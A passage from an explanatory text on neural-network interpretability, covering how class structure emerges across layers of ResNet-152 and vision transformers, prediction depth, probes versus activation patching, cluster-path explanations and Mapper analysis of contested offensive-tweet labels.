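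### From two peaks to hundreds in ResNet-152

Doimo and colleagues followed 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, through the 152 layers of ResNet-152. They found two major density peaks among the raw images, which roughly separated light pictures from dark ones. These had merged into one by layer 34. At that layer, the ten most common neighbours were among the 30 nearest neighbours of almost half the photographs, and the most common one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 photographs. These common neighbours mostly showed simple patterns on plain backgrounds.

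Two new peaks appeared at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. At layer 142 they still held 97% of the images. The adjusted Rand index between these peaks and the true division into animals and artefacts reached only 0.22. This index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of items that they treat alike, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

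The peaks then split within about ten layers. Layer 145 had separate peaks for certain arachnids, insects, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles. Layer 148 had more, some for groups such as birds or ships and others for single classes such as piggy banks. From layer 152 on, there was roughly one peak per class.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis dated 2022, gives more figures for this transition. The table combines them with those from the earlier paper.

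| Layer | Share of 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | Adjusted Rand index between peaks and the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Neighbours became consistent before the peaks did. An index of 0.55 means that "one peak per class" is only approximate, although the most common class made up 89.9% of the images in the larger output peaks on average.

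The output layer kept traces of the earlier groups. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks in order of the density between them, the resulting tree first divided mammals from other animals and placed similar dog breeds close together. More images therefore lie between related classes than between unrelated ones.

How sudden the transition looks depends on the measure. Between layers 10 and 142, an image took 20 to 30 layers to change half its nearest neighbours, while a single layer after 142 changed 45% of them. But linear centred kernel alignment, which compares the large-scale arrangement of images in two layers, showed the layers becoming steadily more similar to the output from early on. The change was more gradual when Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 instead. In the raw digit images, 78% of nearest neighbours already shared a class.

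### Probes and peaks compared

Doimo's thesis trained linear probes on five sixths of the same photographs and tested them on the rest. Probe accuracy in ResNet-152 rose almost linearly with depth. It levelled off around layer 124 for telling animals from artefacts, and kept rising until layer 151 for telling the 300 classes apart. The probes improved steadily through many layers in which the density peaks had no relation to the 300 classes.

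These results are compatible because each layer can move more images to the correct side of a flat boundary without emptying the space around it. The space between classes becomes sparse only near the end of the network, and density-peak analysis detects nothing before then.

The vision transformer in the thesis developed its peaks earlier and more gradually. This network divides an image into square patches and processes them in 24 blocks, along with an extra vector, the CLS token, which it uses to predict the class. Doimo measured this token. Groups dominated by animals separated around block 7, but a large mixed peak still held about 40,000 images. The peaks began to match the 300 classes around block 13. Probe accuracy levelled off at block 11 for distinguishing animals from artefacts and at block 18 for distinguishing the 300 classes.

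At the output, the transformer had about 605 peaks and ResNet-152 had 354, yet both had an index of about 0.55 with the true classes. The transformer split classes into more pieces, while ResNet-152 mixed more classes within a peak. Two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG19, also developed their peaks near the output, as ResNet-152 did, but reached indices of only 0.05 and 0.33.

The number of peaks alone is a poor measure of what a network has learned. An untrained ResNet-152 had between 50 and 100 peaks at the layers Doimo examined. The count also depends on how the method estimates density. The raw images formed four peaks when every point had 30 neighbours, but 49 when the algorithm set the number of neighbours separately for each point.

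### Prediction depth

Averages over a dataset do not show where a particular input starts to resemble its predicted class. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure this with prediction depth, the layer from which nearest-neighbour predictions keep agreeing with the network's final answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the representations of the training set at the input, at chosen hidden layers and at the softmax output.
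2. At each of these layers, find the 30 training examples nearest to the input of interest and take their most common label.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's answer at every layer up to the output.

If gₗ(x) is the nearest-neighbour prediction at layer l and f(x) is the network's answer, the prediction depth is

min { l : gₘ(x) = f(x) for every m ≥ l }.

Suppose the predictions from layer 0 to layer 5 are frog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, and the network answers "cat". The prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the prediction changes again at layer 2. Since the definition uses the network's answer, a wrong answer can have a low depth.

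Baldock and colleagues tested ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on four image datasets. Prediction depths were highly consistent when they retrained a network from a different random start. Prediction depths also correlated across architectures, more strongly between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. Average depth was lowest for clothing images, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches most people's idea of how hard these tasks are.

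Low-depth inputs also had more reliable predictions. In one test, the depth in a single ResNet18 predicted how often 24 separately trained copies would agree on an answer. Networks generally learned low-depth inputs earlier in training and got more of them right.

In 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the margin and −0.69 with a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. Inputs that join their predicted class in later layers therefore tend to lie closer to the boundary, though the estimate often understates the distance for faraway inputs.

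Baldock and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that doesn't reward large margins. The network's average margin was about 0.0002, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and its training images formed class groups only in the last layers. This is weak evidence that small margins cause late separation, because the optimiser and learning rate also differed, and most of the network's layers separated the classes little better than the layers of an untrained network.

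### Four kinds of difficult input

An image's prediction depth can differ depending on whether the image was in the network's training set. Baldock and colleagues compared the two cases by training 250 networks on different random subsets of CIFAR-10.

| Depth when unseen | Depth when in training | Interpretation | Example among birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class | Birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
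| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

An image of an ostrich and a blurred photograph may both lie near the boundary, so a small margin does not distinguish these cases. However, only the ostrich image has representations in early layers that are close to those of its own class.

For the 100 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given", the network's accuracy was 25%, while the nearest-neighbour prediction at layer 4 was right for 98%. Later layers therefore moved these images away from their correct class. However, Baldock and colleagues used the labels to choose the images. A low depth in training means that early nearest-neighbour predictions already match the label, so the high accuracy at layer 4 partly follows from the selection. The result provides no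 way to recognise such images when their labels are unknown, so it cannot by itself be used to correct the network.

### Comparing prediction depth with human disagreement

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) presents DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool that compares three kinds of difficulty. It measures model difficulty by prediction depth, data difficulty by the share of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space that have a different label, and human difficulty by the share of CIFAR-10H's 51 annotations per image that disagree with the original label.

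They applied the tool to a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy. The images that were easy by all three measures were mostly ships and aeroplanes, but the network misclassified some of these easy images. A truck photographed without its cabin had a very low prediction depth, and the network classified it as a ship. People recognised the truck, and the network's layers placed it among ships from early on, so the error came from neither an ambiguous label nor a late decision.

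Other images were easy for people but had high prediction depths, often because of cluttered backgrounds or text. The network classified some aeroplanes as birds, apparently because their contrails resembled a bird's neck or legs. In the opposite case, people disagreed about an image but the network settled on the correct answer early, because the training set contained a nearly identical picture.

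Meng and colleagues present these as cases for further investigation. They suggest causes based on neighbouring images but did not test these causes by editing the images. They had not yet evaluated the tool with users. To keep the tool fast, they compressed the representations and searched for approximate neighbours, so the depths it computes may differ slightly from those of the original procedure.

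### Classes within classes

A decision region can contain several clusters if its class covers different kinds of object. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested whether such clusters appear when the training labels do not distinguish them. One of their datasets had 13 broad classes, each made up of four ImageNet classes. They trained networks on only the broad labels, then clustered the representations within each broad class and compared the clusters with its four ImageNet classes.

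Cluster purity and adjusted mutual information (how much information a cluster gives about the subclass, corrected for chance) generally rose with depth, but less steadily than the accuracy of linear probes trained to recognise the subclasses. In ResNet-50, both measures varied noticeably even between neighbouring layers. Subclass clusters were clearest at the end of ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 they were clearest at the first of three fully connected layers.

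The subclasses formed much clearer clusters when Nguyen and Kornblith assigned them to broad classes at random, so that one class might combine unrelated objects. The researchers suggest that a network can recognise related subclasses by their common features, but has to learn separate features for unrelated ones. A broad class can therefore become one diffuse group or several distinct ones inside the same decision region.

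Nguyen and Kornblith found less distinct subclass clusters in the vision transformer they tested than in ResNet-50, whereas Doimo found well-developed peaks in a transformer. The two results concern different groupings, because Doimo's peaks matched classes whose labels the network had learned, while Nguyen and Kornblith looked for distinctions that the labels had left out.

Networks trained from different random starts had very similar cluster quality at each layer. However, they often assigned the same images to different clusters, except in the later layers of networks trained on the randomly combined classes.

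### Following clusters as a threshold grows

Most clustering methods need the user to choose the number of clusters or the scale at which to look for them. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) follows the clusters across all scales. It starts with every input as its own cluster and joins any two inputs whose distance is below a threshold. As the threshold rises, clusters merge until only one remains. The merge distances are the same as in single-linkage clustering, which always joins the two clusters with the closest pair of members. *HOLE* describes these distances with persistent homology, a mathematical theory of which features of a shape survive as the scale changes.

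To compare clusters with classes, they calculate purity and homogeneity. Homogeneity is

H = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|,

where Tⱼ contains the inputs of class j and Cₖ contains those of cluster k. It is high when most members of each class are in one cluster. The method then selects the threshold with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity.

They applied it to a vision transformer with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 20 test images from each of the ten classes. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, the last layer. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33. Purity was above 0.95 at every layer, but in the early layers this meant little because a cluster with one image is always pure.

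The selection rule probably exaggerates the jump. If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, which gives a score of 0.715. A clustering with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 scores 0.71, so the rule would select the 200 single-image clusters instead. The middle layers can therefore have partial class structure even when the reported homogeneity is at its minimum.

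Another weakness of single linkage is that a few ambiguous inputs near a decision boundary can form a chain that joins two classes into one cluster, even if most members of the two classes are far apart. These chains do not cause average-based methods such as k-means to merge clusters.

Cluster structure can still reveal changes that have little effect on accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen reduced the precision of the transformer's weights to eight bits, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, while homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Images of the same class were more scattered at that layer.

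### Readable but unused

A class can be readable at a layer without the network using it there. Suppose the two-line network had a third hidden unit, h₃, that always equals h₂ but has a weight of zero in the score. A probe given only h₁ and h₃ would separate the classes perfectly, yet changing h₃ would never change the network's answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists three reasons an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Later layers may not use the information the probe reads. A sufficiently flexible probe may also fit noise in representations that don't contain the information. Testing a probe on new inputs helps with the third problem but not with the first two.

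Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether a network uses it. In activation patching, they run two inputs through the network, copy part of the first input's representation into the second's at the same layer, and then run the remaining layers. If the second input's output moves towards the first's, the copied part affects the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a 12-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count one to ten black shapes in simple artificial images. The transformer counted them with 100% accuracy. At each layer, it has one vector for each image patch and one for the CLS token, which it uses for the answer.

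| Representation | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing an object | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch containing an object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Final | Yes | Yes |

One middle-layer test copied an object's vector from an image with two objects to the same object in an image with only one. The network then answered "two" for the second image. In the final layers, the count could be read from the object's vector, but the network had apparently stopped passing it to the CLS token.

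The patterns held for 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained network. With three or four objects, middle-layer patching often moved the count in the right direction without producing the correct total. The experiment shows that probe accuracy can be high where influence on the output is low, or the reverse, but not how often this happens in ordinary image classifiers.

Prediction depth has the same limitation as a probe. A depth of 4 means an input's neighbours agree with the final answer from layer 4 onwards. It doesn't show that the network had fixed its answer by then, or that the network uses distances between representations. Patching layer 4 would test whether changes there still affect the output.

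Even changing a representation along a probe's own direction can have little effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in a network for puzzles such as Sudoku, removing the directions used by accurate probes affected the output about as much as removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a language model, removing the features most aligned with a probe changed far fewer answers than removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model.

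## How does clustering each layer summarise many predictions at once?

Clustering a network's layers produces a group-level explanation. It sorts inputs by the route their representations take through the network, so one description can cover hundreds of predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a dataset, usually the training set, through the trained network and record the representations at several chosen layers.
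2. Cluster each of these layers separately, usually with k-means, and store the cluster centres.
3. Run a new input through the network and find the nearest centre at each chosen layer.
4. Write down the clusters in order. This sequence is the input's cluster path.

For example, an input has the path 2→5→1 if it is nearest to centre 2 in the first chosen layer, centre 5 in the second and centre 1 in the third. The numbers are arbitrary names, so cluster 2 in one layer has no special connection with cluster 2 in the next.

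The two-line network shows how a path can add information to a class label. Suppose the sums s = x₁ + x₂ are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a user runs k-means with k = 2 on the hidden layer and separately on the score. In the hidden layer, k-means puts sums below about 1.16 in cluster A and larger ones in cluster B. The scores are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so k-means divides them at zero, which is the decision boundary.

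| Path | Sums | Share of inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → low score | 0 to 0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| A → high score | 0.5 to 1.16 | 33% | 1 |
| B → high score | 1.16 to 1.5 | 17% | 1 |
| B → low score | 1.5 to 2 | 25% | 0 |

The paths separate the class-0 inputs below the band from those above it. They also split class 1 at a sum of 1.16, although nothing in the network changes there. K-means puts the border between two clusters halfway between their centres, whether or not the network treats the inputs on either side differently.

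### Counting movements between clusters

*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) counts the training inputs that fall in cluster a at one layer and in cluster b at the next, and calls this count F(a, b). It draws the counts as a Sankey diagram, in which bands connect the clusters. Each band's width is proportional to its count, so the usual routes appear as wide bands and exceptions as thin ones.

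Their first network recognised handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy. They used 30 clusters for its second hidden layer and 15 for its third, and skipped the first because they expected it to contain only basic image filters. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. All four passed through the same cluster in the third layer. They came from different clusters in the second layer, which corresponded to four ways of writing a zero. A few zeros passed through a third-layer cluster that otherwise led almost exclusively to the digit 6.

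Clusters in early layers need not match any class. In a network that assigned 40 yes-or-no labels to photographs of celebrities, most of the "hat" predictions came from one cluster near the output. The clusters before it grouped photographs by other similarities, such as a face turned slightly to the right, whether or not the person wore a hat.

İrsoy and Alpaydın also applied the method to a recurrent network that reads a digit as a sequence of pen positions, clustering the hidden state at each moment instead of at each layer. The digits 2, 3 and 7 started in the same cluster because all three have a rounded stroke at the top right. The 7s left this cluster first, once the stroke had gone far enough down. The 2s and 3s moved to another shared cluster of unfinished strokes that could still become either digit, which the 3s later left.

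The number of inputs moving between clusters in neighbouring layers doesn't always show which paths they took across several layers. Suppose 50 inputs go from cluster A to cluster M and 50 from B to M, and then 50 go from M to C and 50 to D. All four counts are the same whether every input from A ends in C or only half do. İrsoy and Alpaydın coloured the bands by class, which helps if the inputs on the two routes belong to different classes. *LatentFlow* (2026), a tool for networks that process molecules, draws similar diagrams across layers and training epochs, and lets the user trace one molecule's path through them.

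### Four measures of cluster paths

Kroeger and Bindschaedler record the whole sequence for each input and propose four measures for judging the resulting paths:

- Path complexity is the number of possible paths, Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L, where K_l is the number of clusters in layer l and L is the number of clustered layers.
- Weighted purity is the average purity of the paths, weighted by the number of inputs on each. If path p contains n_{p,j} inputs of class j, it equals (1/n) Σₚ maxⱼ n_{p,j}, where n is the total number of inputs.
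- Path agreement compares an input with an altered copy. It is the share of layers in which both fall in the same cluster, averaged over the inputs.
- Decision-alignment faithfulness is the share of inputs for which a second model, given only the path, predicts the network's answer. The second model is a random forest of 100 decision trees, which they train on 80% of the inputs and test on the rest.

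Weighted purity equals the accuracy of a rule that gives every input the most common class on its path. Splitting a path into smaller ones never lowers weighted purity, and it is always 1 when each input has its own path, just as the single-image clusters of Athreya and Rosen were always pure.

Faithfulness also has an upper limit, because a model that receives only the path must give the same answer for every input on it. The model agrees with the network most often when it gives the network's most common answer for that path. On any set of inputs, faithfulness therefore can't exceed the weighted purity calculated from the network's answers instead of the correct labels.

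### A network that relies on coloured patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether paths reveal a misleading cue by adding coloured patches to photographs of cats and dogs. They put a small red patch on cats and a blue patch on dogs with 90% probability. A convolutional network trained on these images reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern of patches. Its accuracy fell to 54% when they randomised the patch colours, so the network depended almost entirely on the patches.

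They clustered four layers of this network, using two clusters in each of the first three layers and three in the last. That allows 24 paths through the clusters, but 9,997 of the 10,000 training images followed one of just three.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other or unlisted |
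| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours, about 80–90 images each |

The weighted purity of these three paths is

(4,526 + 4,531 + 431) / (4,578 + 4,572 + 847) = 9,488 / 9,997 ≈ 0.95.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler report 0.96 for test images with the usual patches and 0.54 for those with random colours.

The third path contains the images without a usable cue. Their patches are not reliably red or blue, and the most common class makes up only 51% of the images. This path differs from the red one only in the last layer, so the first three layers effectively separate blue patches from all others. With only two clusters in the last layer, the third group could not have had a cluster of its own.

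The 41 dogs on the red path probably received a red patch by chance. Each of the other random colours appears on about 80 to 90 images. If red was equally likely, about half that number of dogs, or 40 to 45, would have received it. The same reasoning roughly accounts for the 52 cats on the blue path. These images lower the paths' purity, but they support the conclusion that the paths follow patch colour rather than the animal.

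The researchers in this experiment knew which cue to look for. If the cue were unknown, a user would have to recognise what the images on a path have in common and then edit images to test it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

### Faithfulness in a hair-colour classifier

The next network sorted celebrity photographs into five classes: bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair. It classified 87% of test images correctly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered 10,000 training images at four layers, the last containing the class scores. They fixed the number of clusters at five in each of the three earlier layers and varied it in the last.

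| Layers that provide information | Clusters in the last layer | Possible paths | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 5 | 5 | 71% |
| Three earlier layers | 1 | 125 | 78% |
| All four | 5 | 625 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 1,250 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | 1,875 | About 90% |

The class scores completely determine the network's answer, yet five clusters of those scores reproduced it for only 71% of inputs. Although there are also five classes, k-means does not use the boundaries between them, so it may split a common or varied class across clusters and put parts of two others in the same cluster.

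Adding the earlier layers raised faithfulness to 81% by restoring some of the information lost when k-means clustered the scores. The increase doesn't show that the earlier layers influence the answer in any way that the scores don't capture. The table also lacks a simple baseline, such as the score from always predicting the network's most common answer.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to using complex second models in such tests. The second model stands in for the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction. If it is complex, an explanation can score high on faithfulness even though no reader could follow the steps. They use a simple linear model instead, and check that the score falls when they replace an explanation's concepts with random ones. The measures used in earlier work failed this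 check.

Their objection applies to the random forest, since nobody can follow 100 trees in their head. A table of the network's most common answer on each path would be easier to read and just as accurate for paths with many inputs, though it would not cover new paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler do not report a test with random cluster centres, which could show how much of the 90% comes from k-means finding meaningful groups and how much from just dividing the representations into many small regions.

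Clustering the last layer can lose less information than this. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) clustered the training images of each class separately, so every cluster belonged to one class. The network identified 200 species of bird with 79.1% accuracy, and giving each image the class of its nearest cluster centre was 78.6% accurate. But this method needed the correct labels and five centres per species, or 1,000 centres.

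Boubekki and Clemmensen also clustered the representations of small image regions and predicted the class whose clusters contained the most regions. This gave 75.2% accuracy with the network's last block of layers and 52.8% with its last three blocks combined. On a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.9%. Earlier layers had raised faithfulness in the hair-colour experiment. The results probably differ because the methods combine layers differently. Boubekki and Clemmensen joined the layers into one vector before clustering, so variation unrelated to class affected every distance. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered each layer separately, and their random forest could ignore the less useful ones.

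### Choosing the number of clusters

Having too few clusters puts inputs that the network treats differently in the same group, while having too many gives the reader more groups than necessary. İrsoy and Alpaydın consider the first mistake worse and recommend starting with a large number. Kroeger and Bindschaedler increase the number and choose the smallest one at which faithfulness levels off and path complexity has grown only slightly.

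*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this kind of choice as a single objective. The user minimises

error + λ × complexity,

where λ sets how much error the user will accept for a simpler explanation. In the hair-colour experiment, the error can be 100% minus the faithfulness, and the complexity can be the number of possible paths. Going from 10 to 15 final clusters gains about 2 percentage points for 625 extra paths, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.0032 points per path. Going from 1 to 10 gains 10 points for 1,125 extra paths, which is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.0089. Among the four settings that use the earlier layers, no value of λ favours five final clusters, although one per class may seem the natural choice.

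Most possible paths never occur, so a person has fewer to read than the number of possible paths suggests. With five clusters in every layer, only 131 of the 625 possible hair-colour paths appeared. The ten most common contained about 60% of the images, and the top 40 contained 93%. *ExplainReduce* (2025) found similar redundancy in collections of local explanations. A larger collection covers more of a model's behaviour but is harder to understand. A small, well-chosen subset often matched the model as closely as the full collection did.

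Readability also depends on what the clusters contain. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeatedly splits clusters in two and shows the examples nearest to each centre. For ImageNet's grasshopper class, these clusters corresponded to visible parts such as antennae and eyes. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each input with a few active features, were harder to name. The paper makes this comparison for only one class, as an illustration.

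### How stable are the paths?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler altered validation images for the hair-colour network and measured how often the clusters changed. They also report accuracy, which appears to measure how often the prediction stayed the same, because it is 100% for unaltered images even though the network got only about 86% of validation labels right.

| Change to the image | Path agreement | Prediction unchanged |
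|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation up to 0.10 | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Rotation by up to 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift by up to 5% of the image size | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Rotation and shift as above, with size changes of up to 10% | 77.4% | 90.4% |

With noise of 0.50 or more, path agreement fell below 40%, while 73% of predictions stayed the same. The 96% agreement under noise reported in the paper's abstract holds only when the noise is mild.

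Small shifts changed the paths more than rotations did, possibly because the first clustered layer keeps a separate set of activations for each position in the image, so moving a face changes many of them. An average agreement of 80% means that, on average, 0.8 out of four clusters changed per image.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that falling path agreement could warn users of a problem before predictions change. The results for shifted images fit this idea, but a path can change without an important change in the network's processing. In the two-line network, an input whose sum moves from 1.15 to 1.17 switches from cluster A to cluster B, although its class stays the same and its score hardly changes. Recording each input's distance from the nearest cluster border would help separate such cases from larger movements.

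### Paths that mix blond and brown hair

Looking at the images on a path can reveal mistakes that many predictions have in common. Kroeger and Bindschaedler inspected three paths that ended in the prediction "blond":

- Path 4→0→0→2 contained mostly women with dark blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds. Several images labelled "brown" were also on this path.
- Path 3→0→0→2 contained mostly people with platinum blond hair against black or white backgrounds. The displayed images included no errors.
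- Path 2→2→4→2 contained eight images of people with very light brown hair and the same hairstyle. The network's prediction disagreed with the label for four of them.

The first two paths differ only in the first clustered layer, which seems to separate images by their overall colours. The researchers suggest that the errors on the first path arose because the background and the person's gender outweighed hair colour. They suspect that the labels on the third path are wrong or the hair colour is ambiguous.

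A path for brown hair raised a similar question about labels. It contained mostly men in business clothes with short, dark hair, including five labelled "black" who looked much like the others. The researchers based these interpretations on samples of the images. They did not change the backgrounds or ask people to relabel the hair, so they could not confirm whether the network or the labels caused each disagreement.

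### Paths in a vision transformer

Larger networks need a coarser selection of layers. For a vision transformer that recognises ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters for each of three blocks and 100 for the class scores. This gives 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 possible paths. The 150,000 images followed 28,712 of them, or 3.6%.

The 3.6% is partly due to the number of images, because 150,000 images can't occupy more than 150,000 of the 800,000 paths. But if each image had taken a path at random, the images would have occupied about 137,000 different paths. They occupied about a fifth of that number, so they are concentrated on certain paths.

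Reading the paths would still take a long time. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images, and the top 1,000 covered 47%. The other 27,712 paths averaged about three images each, too few to show reliably what the images on a path have in common.

To describe clusters without inspecting all these paths by hand, the researchers compared paths that differed in only one layer. They showed groups of images from these paths to gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to name the visual feature that distinguished each group. In one comparison, it distinguished clear skies from cloudy ones, and natural perches from artificial ones. Other labels, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", were too broad to explain much. The labels also describe differences that gpt-4o-mini found between the groups, which may not be the features the transformer used to separate them.

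### Comparison with nearest-neighbour explanations

Cluster paths developed from a method that explains each prediction with similar training examples. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find an input's k nearest training examples at every layer, with k = 75, and check whether the labels of these neighbours support the prediction. For an input x and a candidate class j, the nonconformity α(x, j) is the total number of neighbours, across all layers, whose label is not j.

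The method compares this number with the nonconformity of labelled examples held out of training. The support for class j is the share of those examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as α(x, j). The method predicts the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on two digit tasks and one traffic-sign task.

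The neighbours can suggest why a network made a mistake. A ResNet classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed tennis players, mostly in white clothes on grass. This supports their suggestion that the ball contributed to the first prediction, though cropping also altered the rest of the picture.

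In the coloured-patch experiment, nearest neighbours and cluster paths revealed the same cue. Even after Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the patches, more than 90% of the neighbours of red-patched images also had red patches at every layer tested. The neighbour method gives up to 75 examples per layer for each input. A cluster path gives only one cluster per layer and shows which other inputs followed the same path. This shorter description hides borderline cases, because an input halfway between two clusters is assigned to only one, even though its neighbours may come from both.

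Cluster paths also need much less storage than the neighbour method, because they keep only the cluster centres instead of the representations of all the training examples. For the vision transformer above, the centres contain about 146,000 numbers, or 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing the representations of all 150,000 images at the same four layers would take about 2 gigabytes, plus the index that speeds up the search. A user who wants to see the images on a path must still keep those images and a record of their paths.

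Both methods can flag unfamiliar inputs: nearest neighbours when few neighbours support the prediction, and cluster paths when few training examples took the same path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared the two on networks trained with faces, house numbers and small photographs. They measured the probability that a method would score a familiar input as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Cluster paths averaged 0.97 for each network, compared with 0.83, 0.95 and 0.79 for nearest neighbours.

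These results come from a modified version of cluster paths that reduces each layer's activations to six summary statistics, such as their mean and variance, and groups these with a statistical model instead of k-means. The researchers chose the number of clusters using images from a collection that was also one of the test's seven sources of unfamiliar inputs, which may have favoured their method.

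## Which ambiguities are shared by many predictions?

One cluster path in the hair-colour network mixed blond and brown hair, but inspecting its images did not show whether the network or the labels were wrong. Researchers can look for such shared ambiguities with three methods. Mapper groups inputs by their representations, GRAPHIC groups classes that a network confuses, and borderline-image prototypes summarise artificial images close to the boundary.

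### How Mapper works

Mapper turns a cloud of points into a graph that shows which parts of the cloud connect. Rair and colleagues used it to group the tweets that five people had each judged offensive or not. The dataset has 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. From the trained RoBERTa-Large, they took the last-layer representation of each test tweet, a vector of 1,024 numbers, and applied four steps:

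1. Choose a lens, which is a function that reduces each vector to one number. One of their lenses gives a tweet's position along the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. Cover the range of the lens with 40 intervals, each overlapping its neighbours by 30%. A tweet in an overlap belongs to both intervals.
3. Cluster the tweets in each interval separately, using their full vectors. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups, chooses their number itself and leaves out isolated points as noise.
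4. Draw a node for each cluster, and an edge between any two clusters that share a tweet.

If two tweets have the same lens value but are far apart in the full space, step 3 keeps them in separate clusters. The overlaps in step 2 let a long or curved group stay connected, whereas k-means would cut it into pieces. A connected component is a set of nodes that the edges link into one piece.

The result depends on the settings. Distinct regions merged with fewer than 30 intervals, and the graph broke into fragments with more than 50. Rair and colleagues therefore used six lenses, two of them random directions, and averaged the results.

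### Confident answers to contested tweets

Rair and colleagues measured each component's purity twice, once with the model's predicted labels and once with the human majority labels. The table gives the share of components that were at least 90% pure, along with the model's accuracy.

| Human votes | Pure by predicted label | Pure by human label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.5% | 81.8% | 95.4% |
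| 4–1 | 98.0% | 54.8% | 82.2% |
| 3–2 | 98.0% | 31.5% | 61.5% |

The model gave nearly every component a single label, even where the annotators split 3–2. In Rair and colleagues' graph of these tweets, only one component changed gradually from "not offensive" to "offensive". Most of the contested tweets lay in groups, each on one side of the decision boundary, rather than along it.

Low purity by human label is largely to be expected given the model's overall accuracy of 61.5%. If every tweet in a component gets the same prediction, the share of tweets whose human label matches it is the model's accuracy on that component. Most large components must therefore contain both human labels, unless the errors are concentrated in a few of them. Small components can be pure by chance, since two randomly chosen tweets with 3–2 label splits have the same majority label about half the time.

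The majority label is also unstable for a tweet whose annotators split 3–2. If each new annotator had a 60% chance of siding with the original majority, a second panel of five would reach the same verdict only about 68% of the time. The model's accuracy of 61.5% is not far below that. Much of the mixing therefore comes from the labels rather than from mistakes by the model.

Purity also doesn't measure confidence. A component would be perfectly pure even if the model favoured the same class by only a tiny margin for every tweet in it. The evidence that the model is confident comes from three tweets that Rair and colleagues picked from components with mixed human labels. The model's confidence on these was between 96.4% and 97.2%. One tweet accused Florida's governor of trying to kill people during the pandemic. Three of the five annotators found it offensive, but the model answered "not offensive"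 with 96.4% confidence. These examples show that the model can be confident when annotators disagree, but we can't tell how often this happens from three hand-picked tweets.

### Is the high purity built in?

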